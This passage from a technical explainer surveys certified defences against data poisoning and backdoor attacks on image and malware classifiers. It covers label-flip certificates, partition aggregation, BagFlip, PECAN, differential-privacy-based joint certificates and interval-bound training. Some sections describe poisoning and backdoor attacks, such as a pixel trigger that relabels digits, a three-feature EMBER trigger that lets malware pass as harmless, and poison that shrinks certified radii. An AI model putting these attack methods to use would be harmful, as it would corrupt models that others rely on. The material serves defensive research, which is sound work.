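With q = 0.1, a certificate for one flipped label requires p to be at least 99.25%. For 100 flipped labels, the loser's share must be below 10⁻¹⁵³, and no number of sampled votes could establish that. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculate a bound on the vote share instead of sampling. Their base model is a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed image features. Its output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, each 0 or 1, and it predicts "1" if the sum is at least one half. Random flips make this a sum of independent random terms, so the Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that it falls on the wrong side of one half. The resulting certificate has no error rate and takes about as long to compute as an ordinary prediction. A tighter but slower formula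 certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept a certified accuracy of 50% with up to 175 flipped labels. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions, while the defended model had a certified accuracy of 81.3%.

Levine and Feizi soon improved on these numbers with a version of partition aggregation for label attacks. All models share features learned from all the images without their labels, and each model then learns from the labels in its own part. The defender assigns images to parts by their position in a sorted list, so a flipped label affects only one part. The median certificate was 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST; Rosenfeld and colleagues had certified fewer than 200 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate even with 1,000 parts, twice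 the accuracy of partition aggregation with as many parts when the attacker could also alter the images.

The latest advance, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026), calculates how many label flips each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. It then finds the combination of models that the attacker can corrupt with the fewest flips. In the ten-model example, the attacker has to change three votes. If each of the seven models that vote for "1" changes its vote only at the fifteenth flip, overturning the result takes 45 flips, and the certificate is 44 instead of 2.

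The main experiments use infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler model called a kernel method. With strong enough regularization (a penalty that keeps the model simple), each training label pushes the prediction by an amount that depends only on how similar its image is to the test image. The attacker's best plan is then to flip the labels that push hardest toward the current prediction until the sum of the pushes changes sign. With two classes, counting those flips gives an exact certificate.

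These calculations give reason to doubt the usual advice to use many parts. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models could not certify predictions against more than 500, the maximum possible with 1,000 votes.

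Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 in 2020, compared with 219 here, using different base models and a slightly stricter definition of the median. The finding here concerns how partitioning affects a given model, and it is strongest for heavily regularized models. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for ordinary ones. For attacks that can also change the images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition-based voting as the state of the art.

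### Triggers at test time

These certificates all assume that the attacker does not alter the test image, so they protect against a backdoor only if the trigger would not change the prediction of a model trained without the poison. Two methods remove this assumption.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random flips. It draws a subsample, then changes each pixel in the subsample and the test image to a random other value with some probability. If the attacker can change labels, it also flips the subsample's labels in this way. In 2020, Wang, Cao and colleagues flipped entries of the whole training set and could handle only 100 images of digits. BagFlip's calculation depends on the size of the subsample, so it works for all 60,000.

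The random flips also improve on bagging when the test image stays fixed. Plain bagging disregards the vote of every model that saw an altered image. But if the attacker changed just one pixel, random flips could have produced the same subsample from the original image, so the defender can still give that model's vote some weight. The defender groups the possible subsamples by how many altered images they contain and how many more pixels match the altered data than the original. The likelihood ratio is constant within each group, as the Neyman-Pearson argument requires.

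The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST with subsamples of 100, for an attacker who leaves labels and test images alone.

| Attack on the training images | Bagging | BagFlip, 10% of pixels flipped | BagFlip, 20% of pixels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel in each of 300 images | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| One pixel in each of 600 images | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| One pixel in each of 1,200 images | 0% | 0% | 24% |
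| Any number of pixels in 240 images | 78% | 74% | 61% |
| Any number of pixels in about 320 images | 61% | 57% | 39% |

Bagging's certified accuracy falls to zero when 0.66% of the training set, or nearly 400 images, is altered, which is the limit the formula gives for a unanimous vote. BagFlip still certifies some predictions well beyond that limit if the attacker can change only one pixel per image. If the attacker can change eight or more, plain bagging does better than BagFlip with 20% of pixels flipped, because the noise no longer hides the attack but still makes the models less accurate.

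Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB against one-pixel backdoor triggers on MNIST 0s and 1s. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, BagFlip's certified accuracy was about 96% and RAB's was zero. The pixel could take any brightness, so the trigger could change each image by an l2 norm of up to 1. At the settings worked out earlier (σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models), RAB's radius is at most 1.23, which covers only one such image, so RAB was unlikely to certify predictions in this test. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes and on EMBER, a collection of software files for training malware detectors, BagFlip's backdoor certificates were close to zero.

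BagFlip also takes a long time to set up. The bound has no closed form, so the defender precomputes a table listing the certificate for each possible vote count. For MNIST this took 85 hours, or two hours with a slightly looser bound, compared with 16 seconds for bagging. Training the 1,000 models took another 16 hours with either method.

The same researchers later found a simpler approach that needs no noise. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, start from partition aggregation and check each model separately for immunity to the trigger. They use CROWN-IBP, an existing method that bounds how far a network's output can move when its input changes within given limits. (Others have paired partitioning with Gaussian noise on the test image.) If CROWN-IBP can't prove that a model's label survives every permitted trigger, that model abstains, and the certificate treats it as if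 it were under the attacker's control. With N₁ proven votes for A, N₂ for the runner-up B and N₃ abstentions, it covers

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

insertions and deletions, with t as before.

In the ten-model example, if one of the seven models that vote for "1" abstains, the count is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 and the certificate drops from two changes to one. If two abstain, the certificate covers the trigger but no poisoning. An abstention among the three models that vote for "7" does not change the certificate, because those models already count against "1" in the bound.

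On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN's certified accuracy against one-feature triggers was significantly higher than BagFlip's. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 parts was ahead until the attacker had modified 0.63% of the training set, but between 0.98% and 1.63% BagFlip still certified some images and PECAN certified none. PECAN computes its certificates in seconds, while BagFlip's table took eight hours to compute in this experiment. Training PECAN's 3,000 MNIST models took 10.5 hours, but the defender has to do it only once.

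Zhang and colleagues also tried a real backdoor attack on EMBER. The attacker sets up to three features to certain values in 0.1% of the training files, all of them harmless, and later sets the same values in malware so that it passes as harmless. This worked for 66% of the malware without a defence, while PECAN gave only 1.2% a certified "harmless" label.

The second number makes PECAN look better than it is, because PECAN gave no certified answer for 77% of the malware and identified only 21% correctly. Certification was rare because it required 2,700 of the 3,000 models to agree and prove immune. EMBER has 600,000 training files, so 0.1% is 600 rewritten files, or 1,200 insertions and deletions, and a certificate of that size needs a lead of 2,400 votes. When Zhang and colleagues left out the immunity check and counted every prediction, the same models missed 25% of the malware, compared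 with 36% for the best of the five uncertified defences they tested.

PECAN also depends on how well CROWN-IBP works on the network. The tests used plain four-layer networks because deeper ones led to more abstentions. With a stronger verification method and 100 larger networks, certifying the prediction for one small photograph took 42 minutes.

### Few large changes or many small ones

Take the attacker who changes r training images by an l2 norm of at most e each and leaves labels and test images alone. Gaussian noise with certified radius R covers this attack if e√r is below R. Bagging covers it if r is within the certified number, whatever e is. If bagging certifies r* images, noise can cover more than that only when each image moves by less than

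R / √r*.

The table shows this for MNIST, with a unanimous vote of 1,000 models for each method, noise with σ = 0.5 (so R is 1.23), and subsamples of 100 examples for bagging (so r* is 406). The third column expresses the norm as a change to a single pixel, which can be at most 255 grey levels.

| Images altered | Gaussian noise covers a norm per image below | As grey levels in one pixel | Bagging covers |
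|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 255 | any change |
| 10 | 0.39 | 99 | any change |
| 100 | 0.12 | 31 | any change |
| 406 | 0.061 | 16 | any change |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 10 | nothing |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 3 | nothing |
| 60,000 | 0.005 | 1 | nothing |

Bagging and noise give equal guarantees when 406 images each change by an l2 norm of 0.061. Bagging gives the stronger guarantee when few images change a lot, and noise does when many change slightly. Brightening a whole image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, changes it by a norm of 28/255, or 0.11. Noise covers that change on 125 images and bagging covers it on 406. On a training set of this size, noise is therefore stronger only when the changes are faint and limited to a few pixels. Bagging also takes far less compute, since each of its models trains on 100 images and each model trained with noise uses 60,000.

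The result reverses when the training set is small. With RAB's 60 fine-tuning images, adding noise can certify against a trigger of norm 0.1 on every image, whereas bagging with subsamples of ten could certify against changes to at most three images.

Neither noise nor bagging can certify predictions against the clean-label attacks that Hong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, which altered 500 of the 50,000 images. With 1,000 models and the usual subsamples of 500 images, bagging covers at most 67 altered images, however much each is changed. To cover all 500, the subsamples could contain no more than 67 images, about seven per class, and every model would have to agree. Partition aggregation would need at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each, and Levine and Feizi's base models were right only 23% of the time when trained on 50 images each.

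## Certifying changes to the training set and the test input together

A backdoor attacker changes the training images and later the test image. Let D and x be the clean training set and test image, and let D′ and x′ be the versions with the trigger. A poisoning certificate with a fixed test input proves that F(D′, x) = F(D, x). Test-time smoothing, which adds noise only to the test image, proves that F(D, x′) = F(D, x). Neither equation includes F(D′, x′), the prediction the attacker wants to control.

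In the digit reader, both equations can be true even when the attack succeeds. The poisoned model classifies an ordinary 1 correctly, and a clean model correctly classifies a 1 with a bright pixel. The output is 7 only when the poisoned model is given a 1 with the bright pixel.

The defender might apply test-time smoothing to the poisoned model. This proves that the model gives every image near x′ the same label, but that label may well be 7, because the certificate applies only to the model the defender trained, which the attacker influenced by poisoning the training data.

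### Poisoning a test-time defence

An attacker can also target the certificates directly. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tried to shrink the certified radii that test-time smoothing gives to a whole class of images, using the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel value in that class's training images by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (about 26 and 8 grey levels), and left all labels correct.

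The attack solves one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the poisoned data as the victim would. The outer problem adjusts the poison to reduce the model's average certified radius on the chosen class, counting misclassified images as zero. Mehra and colleagues replaced vote shares with the network's average scores under noise, because vote shares change in jumps, which makes them useless for this kind of optimization.

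They then trained five new models from scratch on the poisoned data and certified 500 clean test images of the class. The table shows the results for ships with σ = 0.25. All three training methods are designed for test-time smoothing. The first trains on noisy images, MACER also maximizes the certified radius, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean | Certified accuracy, poisoned |
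|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

Across all datasets and noise levels, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Poison made for one training method also worked against the other two, and against deeper networks. An ordinary poisoning attack was much less effective against models trained with Gaussian noise. It cut an undefended model's accuracy on ships from 93% to below 1%, but the models trained with noise still classified 88% correctly.

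The smaller certificates are all correct. When Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier at test time, the average change needed to fool it on a ship had fallen from 1.75 to 0.13. Poisoning had moved the decision boundary closer to the ships, and the certificates reflected this. The defender had no guarantee about the radii that clean data would have given. However, the attacker was powerful and could poison a whole class, or a tenth of the training set.

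### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

A joint certificate needs a limit on how far poisoning can move the trained model. Differential privacy provides one. Researchers developed it so that people could publish results from a database of personal records without revealing whether any particular person is in it. It requires the results to be almost the same with or without any one record, so an attacker who inserts one record can barely change them.

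A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In this formula, δ is a small probability, not the size of a trigger. M is a training procedure that outputs a trained model, and S can be the set of all models that classify a certain test image as a 7.

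Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is small enough to ignore, and 5% of the models trained on D read the image as a 7. Inserting one record can multiply that share by at most exp(0.5), or 1.65, which gives 8%. The upper limit is 14% for two records, 22% for three, 37% for four and 61% for five. With only two labels, four inserted records therefore cannot change the models' majority vote. Privacy researchers call this extension to several records group privacy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that, for k records, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1).

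A training algorithm is differentially private only if the randomness enters during training. Xie and colleagues point out that noise on the test input therefore does not make the algorithm private, even though the first test-time certificates came from differential privacy.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes many small steps. In each one, the computer picks a batch of examples, works out for each example how to adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on it (the gradient), and adjusts the weights by the average. DP-SGD changes the steps as follows:

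1. Put each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient, and shorten it to length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation τC to every entry of the sum.
4. Adjust the weights by the result.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C before summing the gradients and adding noise, so one example can change the sum by at most C, whatever its image or label. A certificate based on DP-SGD therefore covers inserting or deleting arbitrary examples, including mislabeled ones. Modifying an example counts as one deletion and one insertion. RAB instead adds noise to pixels, where the attacker controls the size of the change.

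As with the other randomized methods, the certificate applies to the outcome of a vote among models. The defender trains many models, each with fresh randomness, and estimates pA and pB from their predictions.

### The privacy profile and the certification condition

A training procedure satisfies differential privacy for many pairs (ε, δ), and a larger δ allows a smaller ε, so a single pair describes the procedure only crudely. The *privacy profile* δ(ε) is the curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, uses the whole curve.

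Rearranging the definition gives a floor for label A's share of the votes after the attack:

exp(−ε) · (pA − δ(ε)).

Every ε gives a valid floor, and the defender can use the highest. (Negative values of ε are allowed.) In the same way, the combined share of all labels other than B cannot fall below exp(−ε) · (1 − pB − δ(ε)). Label A stays ahead of B if these two shares add up to more than 1, so the prediction has a certificate if

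max over ε of exp(−ε)(pA − δ(ε)) + max over ε of exp(−ε)(1 − pB − δ(ε)) > 1.

This condition is equivalent to β(1 − pA) + β(pB) > 1 from the derivation of the Gaussian radius, where β was the lowest possible miss rate when guessing whether the data had been altered. The privacy profile describes the same curve by its tangent lines, without losing information. Certificates based on a single pair (ε, δ) or on Rényi divergence, a cruder summary, are generally smaller than they need to be.

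### Adding up the evidence

The profile is useful because a computer can combine profiles from different sources of noise. Suppose the guesser receives a trained model and a noisy test image, and has to decide whether they came from (D, x) or from (D′, x′). The noise in training and the noise on the test image are independent, so the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the two individual ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

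Training with DP-SGD is itself a long series of noisy steps, about 3,900 for ten passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, and each step adds another term to the sum. The calculation has four parts:

1. For each source of noise, find two distributions on a line that are at least as easy to tell apart as the real outputs with and without the attack. For Gaussian noise on a test image that moves by ρ, these are two normal distributions with means ρ apart.
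2. Put the distribution of the logarithm on a grid, rounding so that the final certificate can only become smaller.
3. Combine the grids by convolution, the standard operation for finding the distribution of a sum.
4. Read off the privacy profile and check the condition.

The experiments used Google's open-source privacy library for the numerical work, because DP-SGD combines Gaussian noise with a random choice of batch, and the result has no convenient formula. If all the noise were Gaussian, the sum would be Gaussian too, and the numerical work would be unnecessary.

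### Additions and removals

An attacker who may make R changes to the training set can add R examples, remove R, or mix the two. That makes R + 1 combinations, each with its own privacy profile. The simple approach would be to take the highest δ among these profiles at every ε and certify against the resulting curve.

The merged curve overstates what an attacker can do. Adding 100 examples might do the most damage at one value of ε and removing 100 at another, but a real attacker has to pick one combination. The framework therefore checks the condition separately for each combination and issues a certificate only if all of them pass. In a test with R = 100, the separate checks gave a strictly better bound than the merged curve.

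For DP-SGD, the worst-case distributions for each combination are known. They occur when every added example pushes the sum of gradients by the full length C in one direction, and every removed example had pushed it by C in the opposite direction. The number of these examples in a batch is random, and the calculation uses its exact distribution. The resulting certificate is black-box tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger one for this training procedure from the vote shares alone.

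### 100 parts, 20 altered examples

The framework also covers partition aggregation, where the calculation is short enough to do by hand. This method splits the training set into m parts and trains one model on each. Each vote is the label that a randomly chosen model gives the test image after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image. Suppose m = 100, there are two labels, A wins 95% of these votes, and the attacker has inserted or deleted 20 training examples.

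The 20 examples can affect at most 20 parts, so at least 80 models are the same with and without the attack. In the worst case, the other 20 all voted for A before the attack and all vote for B after it. The 5% of votes that originally went against A then all came from the 80 unaffected models, where they made up 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of the votes, leaving A with 93.75%.

If the attacker also moves the test image by ρ, the Gaussian argument applies to the 80 models as usual. A's share among them can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9375) − ρ/σ), where Φ⁻¹(0.9375) is 1.53. They cast 80% of all votes, so A keeps its majority if

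0.8 · Φ(1.53 − ρ/σ) > 0.5.

This requires Φ(1.53 − ρ/σ) to be above 0.625. Because Φ⁻¹(0.625) is 0.32, the certificate holds when ρ is below (1.53 − 0.32)σ, or about 1.2σ. With σ = 0.25, it still holds if the attacker changes one pixel of the test image by up to 0.3 as well as tampering with the training set.

In general, for two labels, the condition is

(1 − R/m) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − pA)/(1 − R/m)) − ρ/σ ) > ½.

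The table shows how the two budgets trade off when A has 95% of the votes.

| Examples inserted or deleted (of 100 parts) | Certified movement of the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ |
| 20 | 1.22σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ |
| 40 | 0.42σ |
| 44 | 0.10σ |
| 45 | none |

The first row is the ordinary test-time radius, and the limit of 44 is partition aggregation's certificate for a fixed test image. The theorem also counts a rewritten example as one change, which overstates robustness under Levine and Feizi's hashing rule, where it counts as two.

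Votes also take less compute than in RAB, which has to train a new model for every independent vote. Here the 100 models are the entire set being sampled, so picking one at random with fresh noise gives a valid independent vote. The defender can therefore collect 100,000 votes after training only 100 models.

### Results with DP-SGD

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* started its MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) pretrained on ImageNet. DP-SGD used batches of about 128, a clipping length of 1 and noise of τ = 3. The comparison with partition aggregation used 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 for MNIST. The network for each part trained on images with the same noise that would be added to the test image.

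The framework produced joint certificates on both datasets with either training method. For poisoning alone, it certified higher accuracy than the older accounting did for the same DP-SGD models. Certificates got weaker as training went on, because the altered examples can influence the weights at every step.

An approximation noted in the paper makes the size of these certificates easy to estimate. When the noise is large and the batches are small, each DP-SGD step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ/q. Adding up the steps of E passes over the data, the certificate for two labels covers roughly

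R < τ · Φ⁻¹(pA) / √(qE)

additions and removals. For ten passes over CIFAR-10, this is about 19 · Φ⁻¹(pA), so a vote of 90% covers some 24 changes. After 20 passes it would cover 17. With test noise as well, the two attacks combine like the sides of a right triangle, and the condition becomes

(R/19)² + (ρ/σ)² < Φ⁻¹(pA)².

With 95% of the votes and 20 altered training examples, DP-SGD certifies a test-image change of up to about 1.2σ, nearly the same as splitting the training set into 100 parts. At that vote share, DP-SGD can certify up to about 30 altered examples, while partitioning can certify about 45. This comparison is incomplete because it assumes equal vote shares. Each DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 images through heavy noise, while each partition model learns from 500 images, so which method gets the larger share of correct votes depends on the task.

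The same estimate applies to the backdoor in the digit reader. The attacker rewrites six 1s, brightening a pixel by 0.1 and changing the label to 7, and later brightens the same pixel of a test image. Six rewritten images count as 12 changes. On MNIST, with eight passes and test noise of σ = 0.2, a vote of about 77% is enough to certify the prediction. Unlike RAB's certificate, this one guarantees that the triggered image gets the label that a smoothed classifier trained on the clean set, with the correct labels, would have given to the image without the trigger.

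### Small changes to at most R images

Most of these results concern attackers who can insert any example. In a further experiment on MNIST, the attacker could change at most R training images, each by an l2 norm of at most e, without changing their labels, and could also shift the test image by up to 0.2. These limits describe an attacker who plants a faint trigger in correctly labelled images and uses it at test time.

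As two layers of protection, the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to the training images, then trains on them with DP-SGD for eight passes. The noisy copies of the original and altered images partly overlap, and in the overlap nobody can tell which set they came from. Let w be the fraction that does not overlap. The proof treats the altered images as unchanged with probability 1 − w and as completely replaced with probability w. Multiplying the profile for R complete replacements by w therefore gives a valid profile for the limited attack.

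For two Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance L apart, w is 2Φ(L/2σ) − 1. L has to cover the changes to all the altered images at once, so it should be their total l2 norm, which is e√R if each of R images moves by e. The theorem's formula uses e instead. This is correct if e is the total change, but too optimistic if each image moves by e, as the experiment's description says. The plotted certificates for more than one image are therefore probably somewhat too large.

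The difference matters because the overlap disappears quickly. With e = 0.1, w is 0.20 for one image, 0.57 for ten and 0.99 for 100. At 100 images, the noise no longer masks the changes to them, and the certificate is no better than one for an attacker who can replace the images entirely.

Suppose an attacker poisons ten training images with e = 0.1, and the test image gets noise of σ = 0.2. Certifying a prediction against a shift of 0.2 in the test image requires a vote of 84% without poisoning and about 88% with it. If the attacker could change the same ten images in any way, but not their labels or anything else, the required vote would be 91%. Bounding the size of the changes therefore helps a little in this example, but most of the protection comes from DP-SGD.

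### An error in earlier certificates

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) gave the first certificates for single predictions from differentially private training in *Enhancing the Antidote*. They reported that their method tolerated more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. This result depends largely on a theorem about what happens in DP-SGD when r examples change instead of one.

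If each example enters a batch with probability q, at least one of r examples enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. Liu and colleagues put this larger probability into the standard privacy formula without changing the noise level. This is incorrect because the formula then assumes that the r examples together can move the sum of gradients by at most the clipping length C. Each example can move the sum by C, so r of them in the same batch can move it by rC.

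The problem is obvious in full-batch training, where q = 1. Then 1 − (1 − q)^r equals 1 for every r, so the formula gives the same limit on the attacker's influence whether the attacker alters one training example or all of them.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects the theorem by dividing the noise level by r. The correction makes the proof valid but is very pessimistic, because it amounts to assuming that whenever one altered example enters a batch, all of them do. For ten passes over CIFAR-10 with the settings above and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the original formula certifies about 28 additions or removals, while the corrected formula certifies four.

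The privacy profile, which uses the exact chance of finding one, two or more altered examples in a batch, certifies about 45. So the original radius was not too large in this setting, even though the proof was wrong. With 28 altered examples among 50,000 and batches of 128, only about one step in 400 has two or more of them in its batch, so the neglected term hardly matters, though it would with larger batches.

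Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) had found the same thing for privacy guarantees in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*. Deriving a group's guarantee from the guarantee for one record loses most of the privacy that random batches provide. Analysing the group directly required less than a tenth as much noise in several practical settings, including neural network training.

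### What a joint certificate costs

Certifying a DP-SGD prediction requires many trained models, as with RAB, and each takes longer to train than usual. Training in the experiments used gradients from 50 modified versions of every image to recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. Checking the R + 1 combinations of additions and removals adds computation in proportion to R, which is manageable for the attack sizes these certificates can cover.

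The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. Xie and colleagues measured it in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data and some of the users may be malicious. Adding more privacy noise let them certify predictions against more attackers up to a point. Beyond that, the number fell because the models had become too inaccurate to predict the same label consistently. The defender therefore has to find a moderate noise level by experiment.

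Pretraining on ImageNet makes up for part of the loss, but as with RAB, the certificate does not cover the pretraining data.

The limit on the test image is also restrictive. An attacker has good reason to keep a trigger faint in the training images, which somebody might inspect, but often has less reason to do so at test time. A white square of four pixels on a black background has an l2 norm of 2. Covering it in the example with 100 parts and 20 altered examples would require σ above 1.6, and few image classifiers work well with that much noise. Methods that count changed pixels, such as BagFlip and PECAN, suit small bright triggers better.

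## Bounding the training run without added noise

Most of the certificates so far depend on a vote among many models trained on noisy images or on a small share of the data. The deterministic alternative is to train one model in the ordinary way while calculating a region that contains every model an attacker could have produced. If all the models in that region give the test image the same label, the prediction is certified.

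The simplest region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The box usually also contains parameters that no attack could produce, so the certificate is conservative but still valid.

### One update in four steps

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method of this kind called abstract gradient training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended it in November 2025. The attacker may alter up to r examples in every batch, moving each pixel by at most e. The attacker can't influence the starting parameters, so the box begins as a single point. Each update then takes four steps:

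1. For each example, calculate the lowest and highest value that every neuron could have, given the current box. Do this once with the example's pixels fixed and once with each pixel free to move by e.
2. Carry these limits backwards through the network to get a lower and an upper limit on the example's gradient for each parameter, again with and without poisoning.
3. For each parameter, add up the upper limits of the unpoisoned gradients. Find the r examples whose upper limits poisoning would raise most, add those increases, and divide by the batch size. Do the same in reverse for the lower limit.
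4. Move the lower end of the box using the highest average gradient, and the upper end using the lowest one.

If uᵢ is the upper limit for example i without poisoning, ũᵢ is the upper limit with it, and the batch has b examples, the highest average gradient in step 3 is

(1/b) · (u₁ + … + u_b + the r largest values of ũᵢ − uᵢ).

After the last update, the same forward calculation gives a range for each label's score on the test image. The prediction is certified if the predicted label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score. To cover a backdoor, the defender also lets the test image's pixels vary, which gives a joint certificate.

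If the attacker can replace examples entirely, the defender has to clip the gradients as in DP-SGD, except that the defender limits each entry to between −κ and κ. The certificate then applies only to training with this clipping.

The method assumes that the initial parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without poisoning. It also assumes r poisoned examples in every batch. A defender who doesn't know how the poison is spread can therefore certify robustness to only r poisoned examples in the whole training set, because they might all be in one batch.

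### A one-parameter digit reader

Suppose the digit reader uses only x, the brightness of the top stroke, and predicts 7 if wx is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Its only parameter, w, starts at 0. The batch has two 7s, with x = 0.9 and 0.7 and a target y of 1, and two 1s, with x = 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 0. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each image is x(wx − y). The learning rate is 2, and the attacker may change the brightness of one image by up to 0.1.

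At w = 0, the gradients are −0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, so ordinary training moves w to 0.8. Poisoning one of the 7s can raise or lower its gradient by up to 0.1, while poisoning a 1 has no effect yet. The sum is therefore between −1.7 and −1.5, the average is between −0.425 and −0.375, and the new w is between 0.75 and 0.85.

For a test image with brightness 0.7, the score wx is between 0.525 and 0.595, which certifies the label 7. For brightness 0.6, the score is between 0.45 and 0.51, so there is no certificate.

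The box is exact at this point, since the attacker can reach every value in it. A second update on the same four images nearly triples the box's width to 0.27, with a range from 0.91 to 1.18. But an attacker who alters one image before training starts can only reach values between 1.01 and 1.06, which is half the width of the reachable range after the first update.

This happens because step 4 combines each end of the box with a gradient from the other end. Even if nothing in the second batch could be poisoned, the calculation would give a range 0.17 wide. Gradient descent would actually move 0.75 and 0.85 closer together, to 1.025 and 1.055, because the smaller value gets the larger update. Interval arithmetic doesn't keep track of which gradient belongs to which value, so the box can only grow.

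### Loose bounds inside a step and between steps

Intervals also lose track of how values depend on each other within a single step. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, each between 0 and 2. One neuron computes their sum, and another computes their difference, or zero if the difference is negative. The output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. Intervals put it between −4 and 2, as if the sum could be 0 while the difference is 2. The true maximum is 0, because two non-negative numbers never differ by more than their sum.

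MIBP-Cert solves two optimization problems for each parameter at every training step, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. These bounds are exact for that step, but only the interval for each parameter carries over to the next. Lorenz and colleagues designed the method because earlier work had found that interval bounds could make certified training diverge.

An experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests that most of the looseness arises between steps. Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier for 14 updates on 128 points from half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one label. The table shows the total width of the final box when they bounded one update at a time and when they bounded the whole run as a single problem.

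| Method | One update at a time | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2 seconds) | – |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 207.7 (157 seconds) |
| Exact encoding | 198.5 (290 seconds) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

Bounding each update exactly reduced the width of the limits by about 40%, while bounding the whole run at once reduced it by more than 95%. The whole-run limits were as tight as possible, since each was reached by some label flip. Splitting the run into pieces of three updates took 15 hours and still gave limits five times looser than the whole-run limits, so a compromise between the two approaches may not save any time.

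### What interval bounds have certified

In theory, the interval version takes about four times as long as ordinary training, but Sosnin and colleagues usually measured less than twice as long. They needed few updates and large batches, which dilute the poison, to get useful bounds. Their 2024 paper also adapted CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output with straight lines instead of constants, to networks with uncertain weights. PECAN uses a relative of CROWN on networks with known weights. CROWN was tighter for deeper networks, but plain intervals were sometimes better for shallow, wide ones, so Sosnin and colleagues calculated both and kept the tighter bounds.

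On MNIST, the interval method certified predictions against label flips for a linear model that took 32 numbers per image as input. Training consisted of three updates, each on all 60,000 images. Computing the certificates took a few seconds, while training the 3,000 models for partition aggregation took about 20 hours. But partition aggregation had higher certified accuracy at every number of flips, and so did the smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues except when there were few flips. The interval method works poorly on tasks with many classes because the interval bounds on the usual loss function for them are very loose.

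The results were better for predicting household electricity use. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, trained for one pass in batches of 10,000, had a meaningful limit on its error even if the attacker could slightly alter every training example.

The most realistic image test used retinal scans of 28 by 28 pixels, which the model had to classify as normal or abnormal. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network to resist small pixel changes, using scans that excluded one rare disease. They then fine-tuned only its final dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing disease and might be poisoned. When the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the network had before fine-tuning. If the attacker could only flip labels, the same drop took about 600 scans, or a fifth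 of the disease images in each batch.

Backdoor certificates were much weaker. Letting the test image change by just 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50%, even without any poisoning.

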